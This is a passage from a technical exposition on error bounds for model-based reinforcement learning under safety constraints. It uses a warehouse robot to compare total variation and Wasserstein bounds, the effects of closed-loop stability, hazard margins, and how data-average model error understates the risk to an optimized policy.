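For the warehouse robot, whose costs are known exactly, the new bound is $100-50.25=49.75$, about half the standard bound. A cost-prediction error of 0.01 would raise the standard bound by 1 but the new one by only 0.5, because the error adds to the new bound only while the two robots are still together.

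The same steps work for a task of fixed length. Without discounting, the bound is

$$H-(1-\epsilon_c)\,\frac{1-(1-\epsilon_P)^H}{\epsilon_P}.$$

### An example that attains the bound

Lobel and Parr use a two-state example to prove that no smaller bound can hold for every model with the same maximum errors. In the true system, each state leads only to itself, and the first yields 1 per step while the second yields 0. The model is correct except that it moves from the first state to the second with probability $\epsilon_P$ at each step.

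The busy and clear aisles of the three-state warehouse have this structure, and the gap of 49.75 for a robot that starts in the busy aisle equals the bound.

The reverse mistake should worry a safety engineer more. Suppose the real robot slips from the clear aisle into the busy one with probability 0.01 at each step and never leaves, while the model keeps it in the clear aisle forever. The predicted cost is 0, but the true cost is again 49.75.

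In Lobel and Parr's model, costs stop when the discount ends the run or the robot leaves the costly state. The transition error therefore acts like a heavier discount. With a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 0.01 lowers the effective factor to 0.9801 and shortens the effective horizon from 100 steps to about 50.

With exact costs, dividing the bound by the largest possible cost gives

$$\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_P}{1-\gamma+\gamma\,\epsilon_P}.$$

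This share is the maximum probability that the real and simulated robots separate before the run ends. For the warehouse robot, separation and the end of the run are almost equally likely at each step, so separation comes first in about half of all runs.

The following table compares both bounds as percentages of the largest possible cost:

| Discount | Largest possible cost | One-step error | Standard bound | Tight bound |
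|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.001 | 0.90% | 0.89% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.01 | 9.0% | 8.3% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.05 | 45% | 31% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.001 | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.01 | 99% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.05 | 495% | 83% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 99.9% | 50% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 999% | 91% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 4,995% | 98% |

If the standard bound is a share $x$ of the maximum, the tight bound is $x/(1+x)$. The two are nearly equal when $x$ is small, and the improvement is largest when $x$ is large, where neither bound is very useful. When the standard bound is 100% of the maximum, the tight bound is 50%. The tight bound never exceeds 100%, but a bound of 98% rules out very little, and even the robot's bound of 50% is about ten times its budget.

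The tight bound grows with the square of the effective horizon while the horizon is much shorter than $1/\epsilon_P$. When the horizon is much longer than $1/\epsilon_P$, the bound approaches the largest possible cost, which grows only linearly with the horizon. If the horizon becomes ten times longer, the model must be about ten times as accurate to keep the gap at the same share of the largest possible cost, and about a hundred times as accurate to keep the gap at the same absolute size.

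Lobel and Parr also show that the standard bound is the linear approximation to theirs for small errors, so no better linear bound exists. Dann and colleagues conclude that improvements must come from how the model is trained, because a sharper analysis of the gap would improve the bound only slightly. Their conclusion holds as long as the designer knows only the model's maximum one-step error.

The bound again doubles when the model is used to choose the policy. Without constraints and with rewards of at most 1, the tight bound on the loss from using the model's best policy is 99.5 out of a possible 100. *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kulesza and Singh, 2015) gives a bound for models that merge similar states, which grows with the cube of the effective horizon.

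### Failures that count once

A limit on the probability of ever failing counts a collision once, however many steps remain. Suppose the state records whether a failure has already happened. The real and simulated robots can then disagree about a failure within $H$ steps only if they have separated by step $H$, so the true and predicted failure probabilities differ by at most

$$1-(1-\epsilon_P)^H\le H\epsilon_P.$$

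For small errors, the bound grows in proportion to the horizon $H$, because the effect of a mistake no longer scales with the number of steps remaining.

*On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (2017) proves the same formula in the theory of verification, which checks whether a system has a required property. It compares two systems that can imitate each other step by step with an error of at most $\epsilon$ in probability. Over $k$ steps, the probabilities of any set of observable histories differ by at most $1-(1-\epsilon)^k$, and for every $k$ and $\epsilon$ some pair of systems attains this bound. For example, a robot and its model attain it with $\epsilon = 0.01$ if the robot collides with probability 0.01 at each step and the model predicts no collisions.

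The linear growth also appears outside safety. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analyses AI agents that write machine-learning programs and predict a program's score instead of running it. If the agent imagines the run in $H$ stages and scores only the final result, its prediction is off by at most $\min\{1,H\epsilon_P\}$ plus the error of the scoring itself. This bound is looser than the overlap formula because it only caps the linear term at 1. With 100 stages and an error of 0.01 in each, the capped term is 1, while the overlap formula gives 0.63.

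For costs of at most 1 per step and a one-step error of 0.01, the undiscounted bounds compare as follows:

| Steps | Standard bound on total cost | Tight bound on total cost | Tight bound as share of maximum | Bound on failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 4.4% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 49.5 | 36.6 | 37% | 63% |
| 200 | 199 | 113 | 57% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 4,995 | 900 | 90% | over 99.9% |

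The bound on failure probability grows linearly with the horizon and the bound on total cost grows quadratically, but the largest possible failure probability is always 1, while the largest total cost grows with $H$. As a share of its maximum, the bound on failure probability is larger in every row, because robots that separate near the end of a task have few steps left to accumulate different costs, while a single collision in those steps counts in full. To keep the gap in failure probability below 5% over 100 steps, the one-step error must be at most about 0.0005, a twentieth of the warehouse robot's.

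With discounting, the two shares are exactly equal. Let the first failure have a cost of 1, discounted to the step at which it occurs, so that the largest possible discounted cost is 1. If the robots separate at step $T$, the difference between their discounted failure costs is at most $\gamma^T$. The average of $\gamma^T$ is at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^t\epsilon_P(1-\epsilon_P)^{t-1}=\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_P}{1-\gamma+\gamma\,\epsilon_P},$$

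the same expression as for accumulated cost. A separation at step $T$ can change the accumulated cost by at most $\gamma^T/(1-\gamma)$, which is also a share $\gamma^T$ of the maximum. For the warehouse robot, the bound on the discounted failure cost is 0.497 out of 1. Replacing a budget of 5 out of 100 with a limit of 0.05 on discounted failures would therefore not make the guarantee any more informative.

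### No discount and no fixed end

Some tasks have neither a discount nor a fixed length. A delivery robot, for example, drives until it reaches the loading dock. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path with a Generative Model* (Tarbouriech, Pirotta and colleagues, 2021) studies such problems, in which costs accumulate until the system reaches a goal state. A policy is *proper* if it reaches the goal with probability 1 from every state, and a policy that is proper in the model may not be proper in reality.

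Suppose every step costs 1, and the model predicts that the robot will leave a dead end for the dock with probability 0.01 at each step. The predicted cost from the dead end is 100. If the dead end has no exit, the true cost is infinite, although the transition error is only 0.01. With a discount factor of 0.99, the gap would be 49.75.

The simulation lemma for these problems therefore needs an extra condition. Let $\hat V_{\max}$ be the largest predicted cost-to-go of any state and $c_{\min}$ the smallest cost of any step before the goal. In the model, each step lowers the expected cost-to-go by the cost of that step, which is at least $c_{\min}$. Replacing the predicted transitions with the true ones changes the expected cost-to-go of the next state by at most $\epsilon_P\hat V_{\max}$. If this change is smaller than $c_{\min}$, the real robot still makes progress towards the goal on average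 at every step, and so the policy is proper in reality too. In terms of total variation distance, the proof by Tarbouriech and colleagues gives

$$V(s)\le\frac{\hat V(s)}{1-\epsilon_P\hat V_{\max}/c_{\min}}\qquad\text{if}\quad \epsilon_P\hat V_{\max}<c_{\min}.$$

With a cost of 1 per step and an error of 0.01, the true cost is at most 100 if the largest predicted cost is 50. This limit rises to 900 for a prediction of 90 and becomes infinite for a prediction of 100. The true cost can reach the first limit, as it does in the dead-end example if the robot leaves with probability 0.02 in the model and 0.01 in reality. The predicted cost is then 50 and the true cost is 100.

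The published lemma measures the error by the L1 distance $\eta$ and bounds the gap by $7\eta\hat V_{\max}^2/c_{\min}$. It states the condition as $\eta\hat V_{\max}\le2c_{\min}$, as does *Improved Sample Complexity for Incremental Autonomous Exploration in MDPs* (2020), the lemma's earlier source. But the proof uses an inequality that requires $\eta\hat V_{\max}\le c_{\min}/2$. The dead end without an exit satisfies the stated condition, since its L1 error of 0.02 times its predicted cost of 100 is exactly 2, but its true cost is infinite.

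The ratio $\hat V_{\max}/c_{\min}$ acts as the effective horizon because it is an upper bound on the expected number of steps to the goal in the model. The gap again grows with the square of this ratio. With a discount, the designer chooses the effective horizon, but here it depends on the policy and the transitions, so an error in the model can also make the horizon look too short.

Safety costs of 0 or 1 violate the lemma's condition because $c_{\min}$ is then 0. Suppose a robot waits at no cost in a parking bay. The model predicts that at each step it will leave for the dock with probability one in a million. In reality, it leaves with the same probability for a busy aisle, where it incurs a cost before returning to the bay. The predicted total cost is 0, but the real total is infinite because the robot repeats this loop forever. This can happen with any nonzero model error, however small.

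Tarbouriech and colleagues handle zero costs by raising every cost to a small positive minimum while planning, and they compare the resulting policy only with policies whose expected time to the goal is at most a fixed multiple of the shortest possible. The number of samples needed to come within $\epsilon$ of the best such policy then grows as $1/\epsilon^3$, compared with $1/\epsilon^2$ when all costs are strictly positive.

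Their analysis also shows that the lemma overstates how much data a long horizon requires. Applying it directly to problems with positive costs gives a sample requirement that grows with the fourth power of the largest optimal cost-to-go. A finer argument based on variances reduces this to the third power. *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* states the fact behind this argument for tasks of $H$ steps. The expected variances of the next state's cost-to-go add up to the variance of the total cost, which is at most about $H^2$, whereas a cost-to-go that varied by $H$ at every step would give $H^3$. Sampling errors are therefore typically smaller than the worst case by a factor of about $\sqrt H$, which reduces the required data by a factor of about $H$. This saving applies to models estimated from independent samples. It does not apply to a simulator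 with a systematic error, such as a missing wall, because the error is the same on every run and more runs do not reduce it.

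## Bounds for continuous states

The bounds so far are of little use for a robot that moves precisely in a continuous space, because total variation distance ignores how near two states are. If the robot stops 2.000 m along an aisle and the model predicts 2.001 m, the distance is 1, the same as if the model had predicted a different building. Fan and Ramadge (2020), in *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the distance is 1 for any two deterministic predictions that differ at all. With $\epsilon_P=1$ and a discount of 0.99, the standard bound on the cost gap is 9,900 and the tight bound is 99, while the largest possible cost is 100.

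Random noise makes the two predictions overlap. If both positions have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 mm, a shift of 1 mm gives a total variation distance of 0.38. A standard deviation of 10 mm lowers this to 0.04, and one of about 40 mm lowers it to the warehouse robot's 0.01. The same 1 mm error therefore gives a larger total variation distance when the robot moves more precisely.

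### Wasserstein distance and Lipschitz constants

The Wasserstein distance takes into account how far apart the outcomes are. Total variation is the smallest probability with which a coupled pair of outcomes can differ, and the Wasserstein distance is the smallest *average distance* between them:

$$W(p,q)=\inf\ \mathbb{E}\big[d(X,Y)\big],$$

where $X$ has distribution $p$, $Y$ has distribution $q$, and the infimum runs over all ways of drawing them together. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, give both definitions. For the two predictions above, the Wasserstein distance is 1 mm.

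The Wasserstein distance also gives sensible values when the model gets the randomness wrong. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, describe an environment that randomly adds $c_1$ to the state or subtracts it, and a model that does the same with $c_2$. From a given state, the total variation distance is 1 whenever the two constants differ, but the Wasserstein distance is $|c_1-c_2|$. The course notes *Model approximation* treat a model that leaves out zero-mean noise. Its Wasserstein error is the average size of the noise.

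To turn a distance between states into a difference in cost, one needs to know how fast the cost-to-go changes with the state. The Lipschitz constant of a function $g$ is its steepest slope:

$$L_g=\sup_{x\ne y}\frac{|g(x)-g(y)|}{d(x,y)}.$$

If the cost-to-go has a Lipschitz constant of 10 per metre, moving the robot by 1 mm changes it by at most 0.01.

The exact identity for the cost gap contains the term $\sum_{s'}(P-\hat P)\hat V(s')$. Draw $X$ from the true next-state distribution and $Y$ from the predicted one. The term equals $\mathbb{E}[\hat V(X)-\hat V(Y)]$, which is at most $L_V\,\mathbb{E}[d(X,Y)]$ however one couples the two, and the best coupling gives $L_V\,W(P,\hat P)$. This replaces total variation times range in the earlier proof, and the other steps stay the same. With $\epsilon_W$ for the largest one-step Wasserstein error,

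$$|J_C(\pi)-\hat J_C(\pi)|\le\frac{\epsilon_c+\gamma L_V\,\epsilon_W}{1-\gamma}.$$

Since the identity has two forms, $L_V$ can be the Lipschitz constant of either the true or the predicted cost-to-go. If $L_V$ is 10 per metre and the model's error is 1 mm at every step, the bound is 0.99. A robot with a predicted cost of 4 would then have a true cost of at most 4.99, which is within its budget of 5. *SPiDR* derives its cost penalty from a version of the bound that averages the error over the states visited in simulation.

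The formula appears to grow only linearly with the effective horizon, but Fan and Ramadge note that $L_V$ can itself be proportional to the horizon. To see why, let two robots start a small distance apart and follow the same policy in the same environment. Let $K$ be the largest factor by which one step can increase the distance between them, and $L_c$ the Lipschitz constant of the per-step cost under the policy. After $t$ steps the distance has grown by a factor of at most $K^t$, so the costs at that step differ by at most $L_cK^t$ times the initial distance. Adding up the discounted differences gives $L_V\le L_c/(1-\gamma K)$, provided that $\gamma K<1$. The transition term becomes

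$$\frac{\gamma L_c\,\epsilon_W}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma K)}.$$

Asadi and colleagues prove this bound for a process with only one available action. When $K=1$, the bound grows with the square of the effective horizon, like the total variation bound. The inventory example in *Model approximation* has $K=1$, because a shop that starts with one extra unit of stock still has one extra unit the next day if it orders the same amount and faces the same demand. When $K$ is well below 1, the second factor stays moderate and the bound grows only linearly with the effective horizon.

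### Errors that multiply

Asadi and colleagues also bound how far the predicted state can drift from the real one. They fix a sequence of actions in advance and compare the two state distributions after $n$ steps. Each step multiplies the existing distance by at most $K$ and adds a new error of at most $\epsilon_W$, so

$$W(p_n,\hat p_n)\le\epsilon_W\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}K^i.$$

Here $K$ can be the constant of either the real transitions or the model's, whichever is smaller. Linear systems can attain the bound. With an error of 1 mm per step, it gives:

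| Factor $K$ | Drift after 10 steps | Drift after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 mm | 2.0 mm |
| 1 | 10 mm | 100 mm |
| 1.01 | 10.5 mm | 170 mm |
| 1.1 | 16 mm | 138 m |
| 1.5 | 113 mm | about $8\times10^{14}$ m |

Unlike total variation, which is at most 1, the distance between positions has no fixed upper bound, so it can keep growing exponentially until the robot hits a wall.

Fixing the actions in advance leaves out feedback. A policy reacts to the state, so the real and simulated robots take different actions once they have drifted apart. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, extend the result to policies that react, and to models that also predict the reward. Their lemma concerns deterministic transitions $s'=f(s,a)$ and a deterministic policy $a=\pi(s)$. Let $L_f$, $L_c$ and $L_\pi$ be the Lipschitz constants of the transitions, the cost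 and the policy, where the distance between two state-action pairs is the distance between the states plus the distance between the actions. In terms of costs, the lemma states that

$$|J_C(\pi)-\hat J_C(\pi)|\le\frac{\epsilon_c}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma L_c(1+L_\pi)\,\epsilon_W}{(1-\gamma)\big(1-\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi)\big)}\qquad\text{if}\quad\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi)<1.$$

The proof follows the distance $e_t$ between the real state $s_t$ and the simulated state $\hat s_t$, which starts at 0. The next real state is $f(s_t,a_t)$ and the next simulated state is $\hat f(\hat s_t,\hat a_t)$. Inserting $f(\hat s_t,\hat a_t)$ between them splits their distance in two. The first part compares the true transitions at two different points, and is at most $L_f$ times the distance between the states plus the distance between the actions. Since the actions differ by at most $L_\pi e_t$, this part is at most $L_f(1+L_\pi)e_t$.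 The second part compares the true and the predicted transition at the same point, and is at most $\epsilon_W$. Hence

$$e_{t+1}\le M e_t+\epsilon_W,\qquad M=L_f(1+L_\pi),$$

which gives $e_t\le\epsilon_W\sum_{k=0}^{t-1}M^k$, the same sum as before with $M$ in place of $K$.

The costs at step $t$ differ by at most $L_c(1+L_\pi)e_t$, plus the cost-prediction error. What remains is a double sum, which simplifies when one adds up over $t$ first:

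$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\sum_{k=0}^{t-1}M^k=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}M^k\,\frac{\gamma^{k+1}}{1-\gamma}=\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma M)}.$$

The condition $\gamma M<1$ comes from the last series, which converges only if the discount shrinks later costs faster than the drift can grow.

Timor and colleagues checked the inequality on 525 combinations of a system, a policy and a perturbed model, and it held in every case. The bound was typically loose, with a median of about 29 times the actual gap on systems with linear dynamics and quadratic rewards and 286 times on synthetic ones. In a few cases, though, the bound and the gap were within 0.1% of each other.

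### A stabilizing controller breaks the condition

With a discount of 0.99, $L_f(1+L_\pi)$ must stay below about 1.01. A robot that stays where it is when it receives no command has $L_f\ge1$, because two such robots a metre apart remain a metre apart. $L_\pi$ must then be below about 0.01, so a robot a metre off course may change its command by no more than about a centimetre. Most useful feedback policies react far more strongly. In one experiment, Timor and colleagues used 30 linear systems with a discount of 0.8, $L_f$ of about 0.28 and $L_\pi$ of at most 0.001. These systems meet the condition easily, but their policies hardly respond to the state.

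A robot at position $x$ relative to its target has transitions $x'=x+u$ and follows the policy $u=-0.5x$, which corrects half of its deviation at each step. The constants are $L_f=1$ and $L_\pi=0.5$, so the product is 1.5 and the lemma does not apply. Substituting the policy into the transitions gives $x'=0.5x$. If the model is wrong by at most $\epsilon_W$ at each step, the drift satisfies $e_{t+1}\le0.5e_t+\epsilon_W$ and never exceeds $2\epsilon_W$.

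The product is misleading because it adds the effects of the state and the action as if they always acted in the same direction. The policy $u=+0.5x$, which pushes the robot away from its target, has the same constants, and its drift can actually grow by a factor of 1.5 per step. A third policy, $u=0$, satisfies the condition with a product of 1, although its drift can increase by $\epsilon_W$ at every step, without limit.

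| Policy | Product $L_f(1+L_\pi)$ | Condition at discount 0.99 | Largest drift after 100 steps, error 1 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u=-0.5x$ | 1.5 | fails | 2 mm |
| $u=0$ | 1 | holds | 100 mm |
| $u=+0.5x$ | 1.5 | fails | about $8\times10^{14}$ m |

Timor and colleagues leave the case where the condition fails as an open question. The first and third policies show that the constants alone cannot settle it. A lower Lipschitz constant tightens their bound wherever the bound applies, but it is not always better. Reducing the policy's constant from 0.5 to 0 here removes the correction that kept the drift small. Timor and colleagues also warn that making the learned model smoother may increase its one-step error. In experiments by Asadi and colleagues on two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a pendulum, learned models with an intermediate limit on their Lipschitz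 constant gave the best policies.

Fan and Ramadge use separate constants for states and actions, which helps when an action has little effect in one step. For a deterministic policy, their condition is $L_s+L_aL_\pi<1/\gamma$. They show that an object moving under a commanded acceleration satisfies this condition if the sampling interval is short enough. But with position in metres and velocity in metres per second, a discount of 0.99 requires an interval below about 0.02 seconds, even if the policy ignores the state. The effective horizon of 100 steps covers only about two seconds at that interval. Covering a longer time at the same sampling rate requires a higher discount, which lowers the limit $1/\gamma$.

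They also prove a bound without this condition for the randomized policy that gathered the training data. It limits only how far the true return can exceed the predicted one. This direction is less useful for rewards, but when costs replace rewards, it is the one needed to guarantee a constraint. But the bound grows with the square root of the error and the 2.5th power of the effective horizon. With a 1 mm error and a cost slope of 1 per metre, its first term alone is about 890, while the largest possible cost is 100.

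### What closed-loop stability buys

The remedy is to treat the environment and the policy as one system. The closed-loop map $F(s)=f(s,\pi(s))$ gives the next state when the robot follows its policy. If $F$ has a Lipschitz constant $K$ below 1, the drift never exceeds $\epsilon_W/(1-K)$, whatever the horizon. Errors still occur at every step, but the controller keeps reducing earlier ones. The total variation analysis leaves out this correction because it counts two robots as separated forever once they separate.

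For a cost with a slope of 1 per metre and an error of 1 mm, the bound on the cost gap is 9.9 if the robot makes no corrections. If it corrects half its deviation at each step, the bound falls by a factor of about 50, to 0.20.

The constant $K$ can come from either the real closed loop or the simulated one. The designer can therefore check the contraction in the model, where the transitions are known, as long as the one-step error bound holds at every state the real robot reaches. That requirement matters for robots that can fall over, such as the one in Fan and Ramadge's example, which falls when something nudges its leg at the edge of stability. Near that edge, a tiny change of state leads to a very different future, so the true cost-to-go is very steep. A simulated robot that always recovers would satisfy the contraction condition, but its one-step error would be large where the real robot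 starts to fall.

Requiring contraction at every step can also be too strict. A robot pushed off course may pick up speed and overshoot before it settles, so two nearby trajectories can first move apart. For a linear closed loop, it is enough that an initial difference is at most $C\rho^t$ times its original size after $t$ steps, with $\rho<1$. The drift is then at most $C\epsilon_W/(1-\rho)$.

Research on uncertain dynamical systems has produced similar results. *Efficient Uncertainty Propagation with Guarantees in Wasserstein Distance* (2025) approximates how a distribution of states evolves and proves that the error bound converges to a fixed value when the dynamics contract. Earlier bounds tended to grow linearly with time. In the paper's experiments, the bound sometimes converged even with a Lipschitz constant above 1, provided the dynamics were bounded. In *Wasserstein Stability of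 Contracting Flows*, Baheri (2026) shows that a single worst-case contraction rate gives a tight bound only for linear systems. For nonlinear systems, he replaces it with an average of the local rates, which always improves the bound.

### Costs that jump

All these bounds assume that nearby states have similar costs. Asadi and colleagues tested how much this matters by generating random ten-state processes and comparing each with a random model. When the reward was the state's number, so that neighbouring states had similar rewards, the Wasserstein error was a good indicator of the error in predicted value. When they drew the rewards at random, the Wasserstein error had no advantage over total variation.

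Safety costs are often indicators: 1 inside a hazard and 0 outside. Such a cost jumps at the boundary, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. Suppose the robot with the policy $u=-0.5x$ starts at its target, $x=0$, and a worker's reach begins at $x=1$ mm. In the model the robot stays at 0 forever, so the predicted cost is 0. In reality a small bias adds 1 mm to each move, so the robot's positions are 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, approaching 2 mm. It is within reach at every step after the first, and its true discounted cost is 99.

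This is the tight total variation bound for an error of 1. Making the model a thousand times more accurate would not help if the boundary were a thousand times closer. A bound for indicator costs therefore cannot depend on the position error alone. As in this example, a policy that maximizes return often runs along the edge of a hazard, because the shortest permitted route passes there.

Noise smooths the jump, because the probability of being in the hazard then changes gradually with position. If the real and simulated robots both have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 10 mm per step, their average positions still differ by at most 2 mm. Their probabilities of being within reach differ by at most 0.07 at any step, so the cost gap is at most about 7. The tight total variation bound for the same pair is about 80, because it ignores the controller's corrections. Even a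 bound of 7 is too large for a robot whose allowed gap is only 1.

### Smoothed costs and enlarged hazards

One solution is to replace the indicator with a ramp. The smoothed cost is 1 inside the hazard and falls linearly to 0 over a distance $w$ outside it, so its Lipschitz constant is $1/w$. It is never lower than the original cost, so a policy whose real smoothed cost is within the budget also satisfies the original constraint. With an error of 1 mm, a 20 cm ramp limits the gap in smoothed cost to 0.98 for the robot that halves its deviation. If the policy's predicted smoothed cost is at most 4, its true cost is at most 4.98. A robot that makes no corrections would need a ramp of almost 10 m for a similar guarantee.

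The ramp penalizes the robot for passing near a worker even when it stays out of reach, so the planner may reject safe routes.

The designer can instead enlarge the hazard in the model. Let $F^r$ contain every point within a distance $r$ of the hazard $F$. If the drift never exceeds $r$, then whenever the real robot is in $F$, the simulated robot is in $F^r$. The true cost is therefore at most the predicted cost of being in $F^r$. This bound needs no Lipschitz constant or additive error term. In the example, a margin of 2 mm is enough. The enlarged hazard then includes the target, so the predicted cost rises from 0 to 100 and the planner has to stop the robot somewhere else.

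A margin this small requires a limit on the drift in every run. If the designer knows only the average drift, some runs may stray further. An argument that Gibbs and Su use to compare two probability metrics covers this case. By Markov's inequality, the probability that two coupled positions are more than $r$ apart is at most their average distance divided by $r$. At every step $t$,

$$\Pr(s_t\in F)\le\Pr(\hat s_t\in F^r)+\frac{W(p_t,\hat p_t)}{r}.$$

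With an average drift of 2 mm and a margin of 20 cm, the last term is 0.01 per step and totals 0.99 over the discounted run, about the same as for the 20 cm ramp.

The designer can measure a margin's effect by counting how often the policy enters the added strip in the model. If enlarging the hazard by 2 mm raises the predicted cost from 4 to 4.3, and the drift never exceeds 2 mm, the true cost is at most 4.3. Without a stabilizing policy, the margin has to grow with time. A robot that makes no corrections can drift 46 cm in the first 460 steps, which carry 99% of the discounted weight. If the drift grows by a factor of 1.5 per step, the margin reaches 6.6 m after 20 steps, and the enlarged hazard soon covers the whole warehouse.

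## Where the model's error is measured

The safety strips around workers in the last examples are wide enough only if the model's error is no larger than stated wherever the real robot goes. A developer usually knows only how well the model predicts the transitions in some data set, but the optimized policy determines which transitions the robot actually encounters.

### Maximum, data-average and on-policy error

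Let $e(s,a)$ be the one-step transition error at the state-action pair $(s,a)$. The *maximum error* $\epsilon_{\max}$ is its largest value over all pairs. The *data-average error* $\epsilon_D$ is its average over the training data. The *on-policy error* $\epsilon_\pi$ is its average over the pairs that the evaluated policy $\pi$ visits in the real environment. Both averages weight each pair by its discounted occupancy, normalized to sum to 1.

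The exact identity for the cost gap weights each one-step error by the real visits of the evaluated policy. If the costs are known exactly, it gives

$$|J_C(\pi)-\hat J_C(\pi)|\le\frac{\gamma\,c_{\max}\,\epsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The maximum error is at least as large as the on-policy error of any policy. Using it in this formula gives the standard bound, which covers every policy at once, including one that an optimizer finds later. The data-average error is the on-policy error of the policy that collected the data, so by itself it covers only that policy. (If several policies collected the data, it covers the mixture that draws one of them at the start of each run.)

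| Error | What a developer needs to estimate it | What the bound covers |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Accurate knowledge of every state-action pair | Every policy |
| Data-average | Held-out transitions from the same source as the training data | The policy that collected the data |
| On-policy | Real runs of the evaluated policy, or an error estimate for each pair it visits | The evaluated policy |

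Even the averages are hard to measure. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that sampled transitions do not reveal $e(s,a)$, because each sample shows only one next state from the distribution. Learners therefore usually minimize the log loss, which penalizes a model for giving low probability to the observed next state. The average log loss equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the predicted to the true distribution plus the entropy of the real transitions, a measure of their randomness. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. But the entropy, though the same for both models in a comparison, is usually unknown, so a developer can tell which model has the lower divergence but not how large either divergence is.

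### From the data to a new policy

There are two standard ways to turn the data-average error into a bound for a new policy. One adds a term for the difference between the new policy $\pi$ and the data-collecting policy $\pi_D$. Luo and colleagues call this version Simulation Lemma II. It starts from the triangle inequality:

$$|J_C(\pi)-\hat J_C(\pi)|\le|J_C(\pi)-J_C(\pi_D)|+|J_C(\pi_D)-\hat J_C(\pi_D)|+|\hat J_C(\pi_D)-\hat J_C(\pi)|.$$

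The middle term is the prediction error for the data-collecting policy, which the data-average error bounds. Each outer term compares two policies in a single environment, either the real one or the model. Let $\tau$ be the largest total variation distance, over all states, between the two policies' action distributions. By the earlier coupling argument, two robots that follow these policies have separated by step $t$, after $t+1$ choices, with probability at most $(t+1)\tau$. Since $\sum_t\gamma^t(t+1)=1/(1-\gamma)^2$, each outer term is at most $c_{\max}\tau/(1-\gamma)^2$, and

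$$|J_C(\pi)-\hat J_C(\pi)|\le\frac{c_{\max}\,(\gamma\,\epsilon_D+2\tau)}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Luo and colleagues measure both differences by KL divergence, and their constants are twice as large.

The policy term remains even when the model is perfect and the true gap is 0, because the triangle inequality adds the sizes of the two outer terms, which would otherwise cancel. With a discount of 0.99 and costs of at most 1, the policy term is $20{,}000\,\tau$. To keep it below 1, the new policy must differ from the old one in fewer than one choice in 20,000.

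The other method multiplies the error, as the coverage constant $\kappa$ of Dann and colleagues does, but for a single new policy. Let $w$ be the largest density ratio between the two occupancies:

$$w=\max_{s,a}\frac{\mu^\pi(s,a)}{\mu^{\pi_D}(s,a)}.$$

The new policy's on-policy error is at most $w\,\epsilon_D$, so

$$|J_C(\pi)-\hat J_C(\pi)|\le\frac{\gamma\,c_{\max}\,w\,\epsilon_D}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

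This bound is 0 for a perfect model if $w$ is finite. But if the new policy visits a pair that never occurs in the data, $w$ is infinite and the bound is vacuous.

Suppose the data-collecting policy follows a long route but leaves it with probability $\tau$ at each step and never returns, while the new policy always stays on it. The probability that the data-collecting policy is still on the route after 100 steps is $(1-\tau)^{100}$, so the density ratio of the new policy to the data-collecting policy at that point is $(1-\tau)^{-100}$.

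| Departure probability $\tau$ | Policy term at discount 0.99 | Density ratio after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 2 | 1.01 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 2,000 | about 38,000 |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | about $10^{30}$ |

The policy term grows in proportion to $\tau$ but soon exceeds the largest possible cost of 100. The density ratio stays moderate while the policies are close, then grows exponentially with route length once they diverge. It grows more slowly when many routes lead to the same states, because the old policy then reaches those states by other routes.

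### A dangerous action once in 1,000 steps

Suppose the warehouse robot can take a shortcut at the start of a run. The data-collecting policy takes it once in 1,000 steps, or about once in ten runs if a run lasts 100 steps on average. The model is wholly wrong about where the shortcut leads ($e=1$) and exact everywhere else, so its data-average error is 0.001. The shortcut actually ends among workers, where the cost-to-go is 20 higher than at the place the model predicts.

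The shortcut raises the return, and the model predicts that it keeps the cost within the budget of 5. The optimizer's policy therefore takes the shortcut in every run and otherwise behaves like the old policy.

| | Data-collecting policy | Optimized policy |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with the shortcut | 1 in 10 | all |
| On-policy error | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Bound on the cost gap | 9.9 | 99 |
| Predicted cost | 2 | 4 |
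| True cost | 3.98 | 23.8 |

Applying the data-average bound to the optimized policy would wrongly limit the true cost to 13.9, when the actual cost is 23.8. Multiplying by the density ratio, which is 10, gives a valid bound of 99. The policy-difference version gives a bound of about 18,000 because the two policies differ by 0.9 at the junction.

If the shortcut appeared only once in 100,000 steps, the model's average error over the data would fall to 0.00001, but the robot would be no safer, because the optimized policy would still have a true cost of 23.8. Dann and colleagues similarly warn that a model with 99% average accuracy can fail at a single crucial transition that a policy learns to visit repeatedly.

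*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) reports a test of three versions of a learned model on one task, in which the version with the lowest held-out one-step error was the worst for long-horizon planning. The versions also differed in how many past observations they used, so their accuracy may not explain the result.

### Selection favours underestimated costs

An argument by Ross and Bagnell explains why the optimizer in the example took the shortcut. They argue that a model may seriously underestimate costs where data are scarce, and that the learned policy then tends to visit those places. The policy avoids places where the model overestimates costs.

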